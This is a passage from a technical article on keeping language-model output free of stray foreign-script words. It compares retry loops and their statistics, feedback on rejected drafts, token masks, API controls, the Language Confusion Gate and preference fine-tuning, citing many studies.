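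The third option is to have another language model check the output. *MEDAL* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to remove faulty dialogues from a collection in six languages. The model flagged 6.44% of them, including about 1.8% for language mixing, and English had the fewest problems. A model can also judge whether foreign text belongs in an answer. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) uses a prompt for detecting untranslated text that allows proper nouns, brand names and certain technical terms.

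| Check | Likely to miss | Likely to flag wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unicode range | Languages that share the script | Formulas, foreign names, quotations |
| Language identification | Single words, closely related languages | Short lines, lists of names |
| Second language model | Single characters in a long text | Technical terms, depending on its instructions |

False alarms matter more when contamination is rare. Suppose 1% of drafts are contaminated, and a check finds all of these but also flags 2% of the clean ones. About two out of three flagged drafts are then fine. Generating these again doesn't help when the flagged text belongs in the answer, as π does in an answer about the area of a circle. It makes sense to run a script check on every draft and use a second model to review only the flagged ones.

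Missed errors set a limit that retries can't improve on. If a share $p$ of drafts is contaminated and the check finds a share $s$ of those, then even with unlimited independent attempts and no false alarms, the contaminated share of accepted answers is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}$$

With $p$ at 1% and $s$ at 90%, this is about 0.1%. More retries don't lower it, but a better check does.

Such checks can also reveal server faults, which is why Anthropic added one to its deployment tests in 2025. A developer who regenerates failed drafts automatically should record how often first drafts fail, since successful retries would otherwise hide a new fault.

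### Why three attempts may not be enough

If each draft fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $k$ drafts fail with probability $p^k$. At a failure rate of 1%, three failures in a row happen once in a million prompts.

But prompts may differ. Suppose that 1% of prompts fail 90% of the time and the other 99% fail 0.1% of the time. The average is still about 1%:

$$0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.001 = 0.00999$$

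The chance that three drafts all fail is now

$$0.01 \times 0.9^3 + 0.99 \times 0.001^3 \approx 0.0073$$

That is 0.73% of prompts, or about 7,300 times as many as before.

| Drafts | All fail, every prompt at 1% | All fail, mixed prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.81% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.73% |
| 5 | 0.00000001% | 0.59% |
| 10 | practically never | 0.35% |

A developer can tell these cases apart by checking how often second drafts fail. The rate is 1% if all prompts are alike and 81% in the mixed case, because most prompts whose first draft fails are from the difficult group.

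Research on other tasks suggests that real prompts differ in how likely each attempt is to succeed. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems. For each problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially as the number of attempts grows. The average of that chance across all problems falls much more slowly, because some problems have a very low success rate on each attempt.

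Several clean drafts don't prove that a prompt is safe, either. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports that a Qwen model had no failures in five samples on each of 4,923 prompts, but failed at least once on 790 (16%) of them when the researchers took 150 samples of each. It failed at least once on 41% of the tenth that a classifier had ranked as riskiest, so prompts with the same initial record carried different risks.

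Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, ran several code-writing tools with three models and allowed up to ten repairs. The first three or four repairs brought most of the gains, and improvements were close to zero soon after the fifth to seventh. This fits a mix of easy and hard cases, though the tools also sent error messages back to the model. For foreign words, a limit of three or four drafts seems reasonable, provided that the program then changes something instead of repeating the same request.

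### Long texts need smaller retries

At one stray word per 100,000 tokens, a text of that length has a 63% chance of containing at least one. If $P$ is the chance that a draft fails, a clean draft takes on average

$$\frac{1}{1-P}$$

attempts, which is 2.7 when $P$ is 63%. Even then, a loop limited to three drafts would end without a clean one 25% of the time.

Checking each paragraph and rewriting only those that fail takes much less computation. The figures in the table are for paragraphs of 100 tokens, assuming independent errors and no limit on attempts.

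| Length of text | Drafts needed on average | Tokens written, whole text retried | Tokens written, paragraphs retried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 11,100 | 10,010 |
| 100,000 | 2.7 | 272,000 | 100,100 |
| 300,000 | 20 | 6 million | 300,300 |

The number of drafts grows exponentially with length, while the number of rewritten paragraphs grows only in proportion to it.

The table leaves out the processing of earlier text, which the model may have to repeat for every paragraph if a program requests each one separately. A program can avoid most of this by letting the model write continuously, stopping it when a paragraph fails the check, and restarting from the end of the last clean paragraph. This also removes the foreign word before the model writes the next paragraph, but it requires a service that can continue a partly written answer.

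### Starting fresh or showing the rejected draft

A program that asks a model to try again can either discard the rejected draft or leave it in the conversation with a complaint. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, compared these options on proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. For each model, they chose difficult problems it had already failed and gave it four new attempts under several conditions. The table shows how many problems the models solved.

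| Added to the problem | Qwen3.6-27B, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, of 137 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| Request, notice of failure | 33 | 35 |
| Request, notice, error message | 41 | 30 |
| Request, notice, failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Request, notice, failed proof, error message | 40 | 12 |

Showing only the failed proof did the most harm. Qwen then copied it exactly in 16.6% of attempts and DeepSeek-Prover in 60.8%. Adding an error message recovered most of the loss in Qwen but not in DeepSeek-Prover, and no kind of feedback was clearly better than a fresh attempt. Keeping earlier proofs and errors in the prompt also used more input tokens, about 9,100 per attempt on Qwen in a longer experiment, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt.

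Other studies also find that models reuse mistakes in their context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models incorrect solutions to the problems they had to solve. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, and it still fell when the prompt labelled the solutions as wrong. On difficult problems from the 2024 AIME competition, one wrong solution lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18%, but GPT-5's only from 88.8% to 88.1%.

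*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found that performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes in a conversation rose from one to five. The user in these tests never said that the answers were wrong, so a retry loop that clearly tells the model so may do better. But a loop that keeps every rejected draft still builds up the same kind of history of repeated mistakes.

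Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, reported a more favourable result for reasoning models. They had models keep a running total over many turns and planted mistakes in the earlier turns. These made later mistakes more likely, even in larger models, but not in models that reasoned before answering. The result may differ from that of Cheng and colleagues because the tasks differ. Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals from earlier steps, while Cheng and colleagues showed models a wrong solution to the same problem, which is closer to what a regeneration loop does.

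A model could also correct a stray Arabic word by copying the rest of its English answer and changing only that word, whereas copying most of a failed proof usually preserves the mistake. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) offers some support for correction in simple cases like this. It reports the most consistent gains on tasks where compliance is easy to verify, but it didn't compare correction with fresh attempts.

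*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) tested a retry loop for format rules. The prompt asked for JSON and nothing else. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrapped all 475 of its first answers in code fences, which made them invalid. The program returned the error message and allowed three more attempts. The fences remained in 165 of the second answers and in none of the later ones. Since the original prompt had produced the fences every time, fresh attempts without the error message would probably have produced them again. Telling a model about its mistake is therefore useful when it makes that mistake consistently, but less useful when 99 out of 100 fresh drafts would be clean.

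In 24 of the 475 cases, Haiku ran out of attempts. Each time, the same field was too long in every draft. The first error message mentioned only the formatting, so in 23 of these cases the model was told about the length just once. A check should therefore report all the faults it finds at once.

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) recommends that an error message state where the fault is, what the check observed and what it expected. This recommendation comes from text-based games. When the fault is a foreign word, the message should describe the word without quoting it, because quoting it puts more foreign text in the prompt. For example, the message could be "The second paragraph contains a word that is not English. Write the whole answer in English."

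One user report resembles the failure these studies would predict. In *Gemini-3-flash fails to translate korean text to japanese text*, KichangKim describes Gemini 3 Flash detecting the Korean character 을 in its Japanese translation. The model translated the text again and wrote another Korean character, 드, then detected that too and started over. KichangKim writes that this happened in most attempts, though the model sometimes succeeded in a single turn. The rejected drafts may have contributed to the repeated errors, but so may the Korean source text, which was in the context throughout.

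Given this evidence, the first retry should use only the original prompt. If that draft also fails, it is worth adding a short note about the problem to the prompt, without including the rejected text.

### Changing the seed, temperature or model

Generating again helps only if the new output can differ from the first. The same prompt, settings and seed (the number that starts the random sampling) will usually produce the same output. At temperature 0 there is no random sampling, so changing the seed makes no difference.

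Whether to raise or lower the temperature before generating again depends on whether the foreign token is the most likely one at its position. Greedy decoding always writes the token if it is and avoids it if it isn't. If the token has a 60% chance at one position and the rest of the answer carries no risk of foreign text, three random drafts at temperature 1 will all contain it only 22% of the time. A program without access to the probabilities could lower the temperature if random sampling produced foreign text, and raise it moderately if temperature 0 did.

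Switching to another model changes more, but two models can fail on the same requests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding models on series of 20 requests. When two models both failed in a series, they first failed on the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with the 5.4% expected if the positions were independent. In 19 of the 280 series, every model failed in all eight attempts.

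Different prompts may trigger language contamination in different models, since their vocabularies and training data differ, but a prompt containing a lot of Hindi could trigger it in several. A developer can measure this overlap by taking the prompts that one model fails on, sending them to a second model, and counting how many fail again.

If the server is causing the problem, changing the model or seed may not fix it, because the retry may go to the same server, as follow-up messages did in Anthropic's routing bug. Switching to another provider is then a better choice.

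### Repairing only the foreign words

*Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) reports that regenerating a whole response often dropped correct elements and broke rules that the earlier response had followed. Its method edits only the faulty parts instead.

When a stray foreign word appears, a program can cut the answer just before it and let the model continue. Zhang and colleagues found that at nearly all of Qwen3-8B's confusion points, the three most likely tokens included one in the right language, so sampling again has a good chance of working. If the foreign token ranks first, the program may need to sample several times or block that token.

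Alternatively, the program can send the sentence to a model and ask it to replace only the marked word. In "check داخل the array", the model should replace "داخل" with "inside". The program should then confirm that the rest of the sentence is unchanged and run the language check again.

Some foreign text should be deleted rather than translated. When DeepSeek-V3.1 inserted 极 into file paths, replacing it with "extreme" would have left the paths invalid, so the program would have to delete the character. If a lottery slogan appears in the middle of a command, the program should delete it and generate the command again in case part of it is missing.

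When the entire answer is in the wrong language, translating it makes more sense than generating it again. Guardrails AI's ready-made *correct language* check identifies the language of a text and passes the text to a translation model. The check would probably miss a single stray foreign word.

### Delay, streaming and the last draft

If 1% of drafts fail and the second ones are nearly always clean, retries add only about 1% to the average computation per answer. Only users whose drafts fail wait longer, roughly twice as long as usual. Checks by another model take more computation because they may run on every answer. *MEDAL* estimates that its dialogues needed four times as many model queries after a feedback loop was added.

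Many chatbots stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. tianpan.co's *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (2026) describes two ways to combine streaming with checks. The program can show the text immediately and withdraw it if a check fails, or hold everything back until the checks finish. The article quotes OpenAI's guide to such checks, which warns that with streaming, "violative content may briefly appear before guardrails trigger". Quarkiverse's toolkit doesn't allow output checks on streamed answers.

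A program could hold back each paragraph until it has checked it for foreign words. The user would wait a little longer but would never see a rejected paragraph. Seeing an Arabic word for a moment is a minor problem, but a command to another program could delete a file, and removing the command's text from the screen wouldn't restore it, so a program should check the full command before running it.

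Developers also have to decide what happens after the last failed draft. If the program returns it, the user gets contaminated text from a system that appears to have checked it. In the example with mixed prompts, a loop of three drafts would return contaminated text for 0.73% of prompts, only about a quarter fewer than with no loop. Whether to return a draft or an error depends on the use. A recipe with one Arabic word is more helpful than an error message, so the program can return the least contaminated draft and record the failure. For a file path or a command, it should return an error.

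## Blocking unwanted scripts during decoding

A regeneration loop removes a foreign word after the model has written it. A token mask acts earlier, by giving every token of an unwanted script zero probability so that the software can't pick one. It takes four steps:

1. Before the model runs, a program turns every token in the vocabulary back into text and lists those that contain characters of the unwanted script.
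2. Each time the model has computed its logits, the program replaces the logits of the listed tokens with minus infinity.
3. Softmax gives those tokens a probability of exactly zero, because $e^{-\infty} = 0$, and the other probabilities grow so that they still add up to 1.
4. The software picks the next token as usual.

If the listed tokens had a total probability of $B$, the probability of an allowed token changes from $p_i$ to

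$$p_i' = \frac{p_i}{1-B}$$

In "check ___ the array", blocking the Arabic word داخل redistributes its 1.4% probability among the remaining candidates, raising "inside" from 77.4% to 78.6%. Blocking would also work if the Arabic word were the most likely candidate, a case where instructions and greedy decoding tend to fail.

### A mask for Chinese characters

*Force Qwen not to use Chinese* (Silva, 2026) gives a short program that lists the tokens to block for Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. The program looks up the Unicode name of every character in every token and lists the token if any name contains "CJK", Unicode's label for characters shared by Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The list has 26,071 tokens, or 17.2% of the vocabulary.

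Silva tested the mask by asking the model to translate "I love China" into Chinese. The model returned 我爱中国 without the mask and "I love China" with it. Silva then turned on reasoning and asked the model to answer "What's 2+2?" in Chinese. The reasoning trace was in Chinese without the mask and in English with it, and the answer was "2+2=4" both times.

This is a demanding test because the requests called for Chinese and the model still couldn't write it. But there were only two requests, and neither was an ordinary English question, so the test doesn't show how the mask affects the quality of English answers. The test also shows the mask's main drawback, which is that someone who wants a Chinese translation gets the English sentence back with no explanation.

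The name check also misses some characters. Characters in the two Japanese syllabaries have names such as "HIRAGANA LETTER A", and the Chinese full stop is named "IDEOGRAPHIC FULL STOP". These names don't contain "CJK", so the mask allows the characters.

Silva's mask applies to both the reasoning trace and the answer. Limiting the script of the trace can change a model's accuracy, so a developer who only needs the answer to be free of unwanted scripts could turn the mask on when the trace ends.

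### Tokens that hold part of a character

Some tokens contain no complete character. UTF-8 stores an English letter as one byte, an Arabic letter as two and most Chinese characters as three. The tokenizer merges bytes, not characters, so a token can end in the middle of a character. The character 国 ("country"), for example, is the bytes E5 9B BD, and a vocabulary may have a token for E5 9B alone.

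When a program decodes a token that holds only part of a character, it gets �, the replacement character for unreadable text. A search for Chinese characters misses these tokens, so the model could still write 国 by joining them. Silva therefore blocked all 1,457 tokens that contain a replacement character, about 1% of the vocabulary. This prevents the model from assembling Chinese characters but may also block less common emojis, which tokenizers often build from similar pieces.

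Zhang and colleagues classify the pieces of characters instead of blocking them all. UTF-8 encodes characters in numerical order, and Unicode keeps most scripts in contiguous blocks, so a character's first bytes narrow down what it can be. After the bytes E5 9B, for example, the third byte must be between 80 and BF, so the character lies between U+56C0 and U+56FF, a range that contains only Chinese characters.

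The same arithmetic works for other scripts:

| First bytes | Possible characters | Decision for English text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E5 9B | Chinese characters | Block |
| D8 | Arabic letters and signs, including the first letter of داخل | Block |
| E0 B8 | Thai letters and signs | Block |
| F0 9F | Mostly emojis and other pictures | Allow |
| F0 | Emojis, rare Chinese characters or ancient scripts | Unclear |
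| BD | The end or middle of a character in many scripts | Unclear |

The byte in the last row, BD, is mostly harmless because it can't start a character. If a mask blocks the bytes that could start an unwanted character, BD can't complete one. F0 is harder to handle because it can start either an emoji or a rare Chinese character. A program can tell which by keeping track of the unfinished bytes and deciding at the next one. Zhang and colleagues count a piece as a symbol if they can't classify it reliably, and they never block symbols, so a rare character might still get through in pieces.

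### When the replacement is wrong

A mask guarantees that blocked characters won't appear, but not that the text makes sense. Suppose the blocked Chinese tokens have a total probability $B$ of 95% at some position, the right English word has 2%, and unsuitable tokens share the other 3%. After masking, the right word has a 40% chance of being chosen and an unsuitable token has 60%. A high $B$ is therefore a warning sign, and a program could record it and send the sentence for review.

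This matters most for text like the lottery slogans in Codex output. When the model is already producing nonsense, blocking Chinese may only change the script it appears in. The Codex log contained fragments of Thai, Hindi and Gujarati as well as Chinese, so a mask for Chinese alone would still have allowed the other scripts.

Token masks cannot separate languages that share a script. English and Spanish use the same letters and many of the same tokens, so a mask that blocked every token found in Spanish words would make English impossible to write. Blocking only accented letters works poorly. A mask on ñ would stop "mañana" but not "se siente like it drifted", and it would prevent the model from spelling names like Muñoz correctly.

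Like a script check, a mask can't distinguish wanted text in another script, such as a formula or a quotation, from contamination. Developers can make exceptions for particular tokens, or switch the mask off when the prompt contains foreign text or asks for a translation. Both remedies work only if someone anticipates the need.

A mask can hide some server faults. In 2025, a fault in Anthropic's software raised the probability of Thai characters. A mask applied after the faulty step would have stopped English-speaking users from seeing those characters, but it would not have prevented the syntax errors that the same fault caused in code. Without such an obvious symptom, the company might have taken longer to find the cause.

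### What commercial services allow

A developer who runs an open model can change its logits freely, and ready-made tools can help. For example, XGrammar is an open-source program that can exclude chosen tokens or make output follow a pattern, as its guide *Structural Tag Usage* explains. Users of commercial models are limited to the controls the company's interface offers.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) explains that its method didn't work with services like OpenAI's because they gave no access to the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. OpenAI now has three features that restrict output, each suited to a different purpose.

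The `logit_bias` parameter is the closest option to a mask. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, a developer can list tokens by number and give each a value from −100 to 100, which the software adds to that token's logit before sampling. A value of −100 makes a token about $10^{43}$ times less likely relative to the others, which in practice bans it.

Blocking one troublesome word this way is easy, but blocking a script could require thousands of entries. To list them, the developer has to know the model's exact vocabulary, because the same number stands for different text in different vocabularies.

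Reasoning models are a bigger obstacle. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI reasoning models* listed `logit_bias` as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models in July 2025, before GPT-5 was released. A third-party guide, *OpenAI chat completions*, says that models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 also reject it. It's unclear whether newer models accept it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p settings when reasoning is on, but doesn't mention `logit_bias`. If the same restriction applies to `logit_bias`, developers would be unable to avoid it on GPT-6 Astra, where reasoning can't be turned off. The quickest way to find out is to send a request that bans one common token.

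GPT-6 supports the second feature, Structured Outputs, which makes an answer match a JSON schema, a description of the fields it must contain. The schema controls the answer's structure, but a free-text field can still contain a stray Arabic word. Stray words can't appear in a field that only allows fixed values, such as "approved" and "rejected". Structured Outputs therefore works well for labels and categories but is of little use for an essay.

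The third feature is a grammar, a set of formal rules for what the model may write. OpenAI's *Function calling* shows GPT-6 Astra using a pattern that accepts only timestamps in one format, such as "August 7th 2025 at 10AM". A pattern such as `[ -~]{1,500}` would accept up to 500 characters found on a standard US keyboard and exclude all non-Latin scripts, along with é and curly quotation marks.

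These grammars apply only to the input of a custom tool, not to a normal answer. They could still help, because the lottery slogans mostly appeared where a model should have called a tool. A developer could also have the model deliver its final text through a tool, though nobody seems to have published a test of whether this reduces contamination.

OpenAI warns that grammars can push a model into long or repetitive text that follows the rules but has the wrong meaning, and recommends keeping them simple. Grammars also depend on constrained sampling, and a bug in that component made Codex switch languages in 2025.

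| Method | What it can restrict | With reasoning models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `logit_bias` | Listed tokens | Unsupported in 2025, unclear for GPT-6 |
| Structured Outputs | Fields and fixed values | Supported by GPT-6 |
| Grammar | Input to a custom tool | Supported by GPT-6 Astra |
| Mask on one's own server | Any token | Works with any open model |

### Why masking differs from discarding drafts

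Masking and retrying can both produce text without foreign characters, but they don't produce the same texts equally often.

Suppose half of a model's descriptions of a Chinese dish begin "This dish is called" and half begin "This dish contains". After "called", the model writes the name in Chinese characters 90% of the time and in Latin letters the other 10%. After "contains", it always continues in English.

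If a program discards every draft with Chinese characters, it keeps all of the "contains" drafts but only a tenth of the "called" drafts. The drafts it keeps are 50% and 5% of the original total, so "called" begins 5 out of every 55 accepted answers, or 9%. A mask doesn't affect the opening, since neither opening has Chinese characters. It acts only at the name, where it forces the model to use Latin letters.

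| Opening | Original drafts | After discarding | With a mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "This dish is called" | 50% | 9% | 50% |
| "This dish contains" | 50% | 91% | 50% |

Neither result is wrong in itself. An English reader may well prefer the masked version, which gives the name more often. However, a mask can lead a model to start sentences whose natural endings the mask then blocks.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, adapted from Park and colleagues (2024). A model writes five digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The rules allow any string that starts with 1, but 00000 is the only valid string that starts with 0. There are 17 valid strings, so discarding invalid drafts gives each a probability of 1/17. With masking, the first digit is 0 half the time, and the mask then forces the other four digits to be 0, so 00000 has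 a probability of 1/2.

The cause is that a mask checks whether a token is allowed now, but not how likely the text is to stay valid afterwards. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states the correct probability exactly. Let $h(y)$ be the chance that the model, writing freely after text $y$, ends with a valid result. Among valid drafts, the probability that the next token is $v$ is

$$p(v \mid y)\,\frac{h(yv)}{h(y)}$$

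In the dish example, $h$ is 0.1 after "called", 1 after "contains" and 0.55 before either word. The formula gives "called" a probability of $0.5 \times 0.1 / 0.55$, or 9%, as in the table. A mask leaves out $h$, so the probability of "called" stays at 50%.

The difference between the two methods hardly matters when stray words are rare. If 1% of drafts are contaminated, the other 99% are clean, and both methods leave each clean draft at least as likely as before. The two methods can therefore disagree about at most 1% of answers. The distortion becomes serious only for prompts where the model would often write foreign text, such as a question about a Chinese dish.

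Correcting it is difficult because computing $h$ would mean considering every possible continuation. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, records rejected drafts and removes their share of the probability from later ones. It can take thousands of samples to start approaching the right distribution, according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025). *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp works well if a few errors account for most of the failures, but slows down when there are many, because it has to encounter each error before it can correct for it. Foreign words are a case with many possible errors, since they can appear in a long text in an enormous number of ways.

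Özgü and colleagues trained a small model, called SHIM, to estimate $h$ instead. It learns from 1,000 unrestricted outputs for each grammar, then adjusts the masked probabilities as the main model writes. On grammars for logical formulas and database queries, its fuller versions reduced the distortion by a factor of four to five, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. They took at most 25% longer than plain masking.

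SHIM would probably help less with a script ban than with a grammar, because it relies largely on how far the text has progressed through the grammar, such as whether a bracket is still open. A ban on Chinese characters is the same at every position, so it gives SHIM no such information. Özgü and colleagues didn't test this kind of ban.

### The Language Confusion Gate

A fixed mask blocks the same tokens at every position. The Language Confusion Gate, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, selects which scripts to allow at each position. It is meant to block Chinese characters such as 加工 in the middle of a Thai sentence while allowing "Python" in a Thai article about programming.

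The gate sorts the vocabulary into four families. For the Qwen3 models, these are:

| Family | Contents | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese and Japanese | Tokens with any Chinese or Japanese character | 27,658 |
| Latin | Latin letters, with or without symbols | 94,666 |
| Symbols | Punctuation, numbers and unclear pieces of characters | 10,355 |
| "Low-resource" | All other scripts | 19,257 |

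The gate is a two-layer neural network that reads the model's final hidden state and produces one score for each family. It can allow several families at once. If any candidate tokens belong to a family that the gate rejects, the software masks those tokens; otherwise it changes nothing.

Training such a network would normally require people to label which scripts are acceptable at each position. Zhang and colleagues used the model's own predictions instead. They divided each logit by the length of the token's output vector, applied top-k and top-p to the results and checked which families were left. For family $i$ at position $t$, the training target is

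$$y_{t,i}^{*} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any remaining token belongs to family } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The gate learns to predict these ones and zeros, while the language model's weights stay fixed. The training set had about 78,000 examples in more than 200 languages. Even for the largest model tested, with 30 billion parameters, training took about 12 hours on two A100 graphics processors.

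Without the adjustment, the gate would learn to copy the model's mistakes. If a Chinese token ranks high only because its vector is long, the unadjusted target marks Chinese as belonging there. The gate lowered the share of Qwen3-8B's translations with stray Latin letters from 12.1% to 6.2% when trained on unadjusted targets, and to 2.0% when trained on adjusted ones.

Three more rules limit what the gate can do:

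- It never blocks symbols or the "low-resource" family.
- It does nothing if the model's leading candidates include no token from any family that it predicts.
- It always allows the family of the previous token, ignoring symbols.

The second rule protects against the gate's errors by leaving the model's output unchanged when the gate and the model clearly disagree. The third rule keeps words intact, but it also prevents the gate from blocking a Chinese character that follows another one.

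### How well the gate works

These are the results on the FLORES-NO-LATIN translations, with BLEU scores for translation quality.

| Model | Chinese or Japanese characters | Latin letters | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% → 0.1% | 12.1% → 2.0% | 12.1 → 12.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.0% → 0.0% | 4.4% → 0.4% | 13.2 → 13.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0% → 0.4% | 8.4% → 2.9% | 11.3 → 12.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2% → 0.1% | 1.0% → 0.5% | 16.9 → 17.1 |

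If the test had about 2,800 translations, blocking cut the number of Qwen3-8B translations with Chinese or Japanese characters from roughly 127 to about three. Greedy decoding and a warning in the prompt had each lowered the rate only to 4.2%. Blocking helped less with Gemma, which had little contamination to begin with, and with Latin letters in Llama's translations.

The training data included translations from FLORES+, which is also the source of the test sentences, so this test may have been easier. Zhang and colleagues do not list INCLUDE, a set of knowledge questions, among the training sources. On INCLUDE, the share of answers with Chinese or Japanese characters fell from 1.67% to 0.18% for Qwen3-8B and from 2.21% to 0.11% for Qwen3-30B. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in all four models.

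The team also tested models that reason before answering, using programming problems written in Arabic and Hebrew. The share of GPT-OSS's answers with Chinese or Japanese characters fell from 0.38% to 0.06%. These percentages fit a total of 1,600 answers, so the number of affected answers probably fell from six to one. The share of correct programs fell by 0.8 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 1.1 for Qwen3-30B, and rose by 0.3 for GPT-OSS. With a sample of that size, chance could explain all three changes.

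The gate did more harm to text that should mix scripts. Zhang and colleagues had people pick out translations in which Qwen3-8B had used English naturally. The gate would have allowed the English in 86.7% of these cases and blocked it in the rest.

They also counted how many translations contained Latin letters in a separate set of sentences where such letters can be appropriate:

| Model | Without the gate | With the gate |
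| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.5% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.3% | 25.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 30.9% | 25.6% |

The rate was 38.4% for the human translations and 23.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues describe the rates with the gate as not much lower than the human rate, but Qwen3-8B's is about a third lower. Some of the text the gate removed was surely contamination, and a translator can often choose between a Latin and a local spelling, so the human rate isn't an ideal. Still, someone who writes about software in Thai would probably notice that some English terms were missing.

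The gate adds little computation because it is tiny compared with the language model. It also works with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a large model in which a smaller model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them. The gate can process all the drafted positions at the same time as the large model does.

### Why the gate would miss Arabic in English

None of these tests included English answers, and the first rule makes the gate a poor fit for the contamination that ChatGPT users reported. The name "low-resource" is misleading, because the family contains every script other than Latin, Chinese and Japanese, including Arabic, Thai, Hebrew, Armenian and even Korean and Russian Cyrillic. Since the gate never blocks this family, it would let داخل into an English code comment and สวัสดี into an English answer.

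Zhang and colleagues justify the rule by saying that low-resource languages very rarely appear in text written in a high-resource language. This may be true on average, but the reports of March 2026 describe cases where they did.

The gate could block a Chinese word in an English answer, but how often it would do so is unknown. The adjustment may help less in this case because long vectors are common in both languages.

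A developer could remove the first rule, since the gate already computes a score for the "low-resource" family. That might work for English answers, where the family is almost always unwanted. But in a Korean answer, the gate has to allow the whole family, so an Arabic word could still get through. Zhang and colleagues suggest finer, language-specific gates as future work, which could also separate languages that share a script, such as English and Spanish.

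For English answers, a fixed mask is simpler and covers more. Blocking the Chinese-Japanese and "low-resource" families would remove 46,915 tokens, or 31% of Qwen3's vocabulary, and keep every English word. The developer would have to allow Greek letters for formulas and turn the mask off for translations, language lessons and foreign names in their original script.

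## Retraining or editing the model to keep to one language

A token mask or the Language Confusion Gate has to run every time the model writes. Retraining instead changes the model's weights so that foreign tokens get lower logits. Developers can also edit some weights without any training.

### Fine-tuning on clean examples

The simplest kind of retraining is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to predict example answers written entirely in the right language. As in pretraining, the loss makes incorrect tokens less likely, but it doesn't penalize tokens in the wrong language more than other incorrect tokens.

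This indirect effect can still be useful. In 2024, Marchisio and colleagues found that fine-tuning on several languages partly reduced language confusion. But the example answers usually come from people or other models, so they may rarely include the situations in which the model being trained uses the wrong language.

### Adding rejected answers

Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), which Hong and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a penalty to SFT. Each training example has a prompt, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. If $P(y)$ is the average probability that the model gives each token of an answer (the geometric mean), the odds of the answer are

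$$\text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$$

and the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} - \beta \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Suppose $P$ is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one. The odds are 1 and 0.67, and the penalty before weighting is 0.51. If training lowers the rejected answer's $P$ to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.11. The SFT part of the loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the chosen answer.

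Lee and colleagues used this method, with $\beta = 0.1$, to keep two small models answering in Korean. They prepared one set of rejected answers with English or Chinese words inserted into Korean text, and two sets with answers entirely in English. They fine-tuned the models on one of the English sets, so the models learned to reject English answers rather than Korean answers with stray foreign words.

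The table shows how many of OLMo2 7B's answers were mostly Korean, meaning that over 90% of their sentences were at least 90% Korean. DPO also compares chosen and rejected answers, but its loss has no SFT term.

| Temperature | Original model | DPO | SFT | ORPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 71.2% | 92.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 1.0 | 46.0% | 89.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 1.2 | 0.5% | 52.1% | 96.8% | 96.8% |

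ORPO did no better than SFT, even at high temperatures. DPO, which uses rejected answers but doesn't directly train the model to copy the chosen ones, did much worse. This is another sign that the clean Korean examples matter more than the penalty.

The penalty did change the model internally. After ORPO, OLMo2's loss was 4.7 higher on rejected answers than on chosen ones, the widest gap of any method. But its answers had no fewer foreign tokens than after SFT, perhaps because SFT had already made them rare. At temperature 1.2, about one token in 300 was still not Korean after either method, though some may have been legitimate English terms.

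Neither method noticeably reduced accuracy on HAE-RAE, a set of multiple-choice questions about Korean language and culture. Lee and colleagues left out harder reasoning tests because their models were small. They also didn't test English answers.

### What fine-tuning can cost

Zhang and colleagues tried ORPO on larger sets of languages, with mixed-language answers as the rejected examples. It reduced contamination about as well as their gate in Llama 3.1 8B, but much less well in Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on the INCLUDE knowledge questions fell from 46.1% to 43.2% for Llama and from 61.4% to 57.3% for Qwen. These percentages are consistent with a test of about 2,760 questions, so neither drop is likely to be due to chance.

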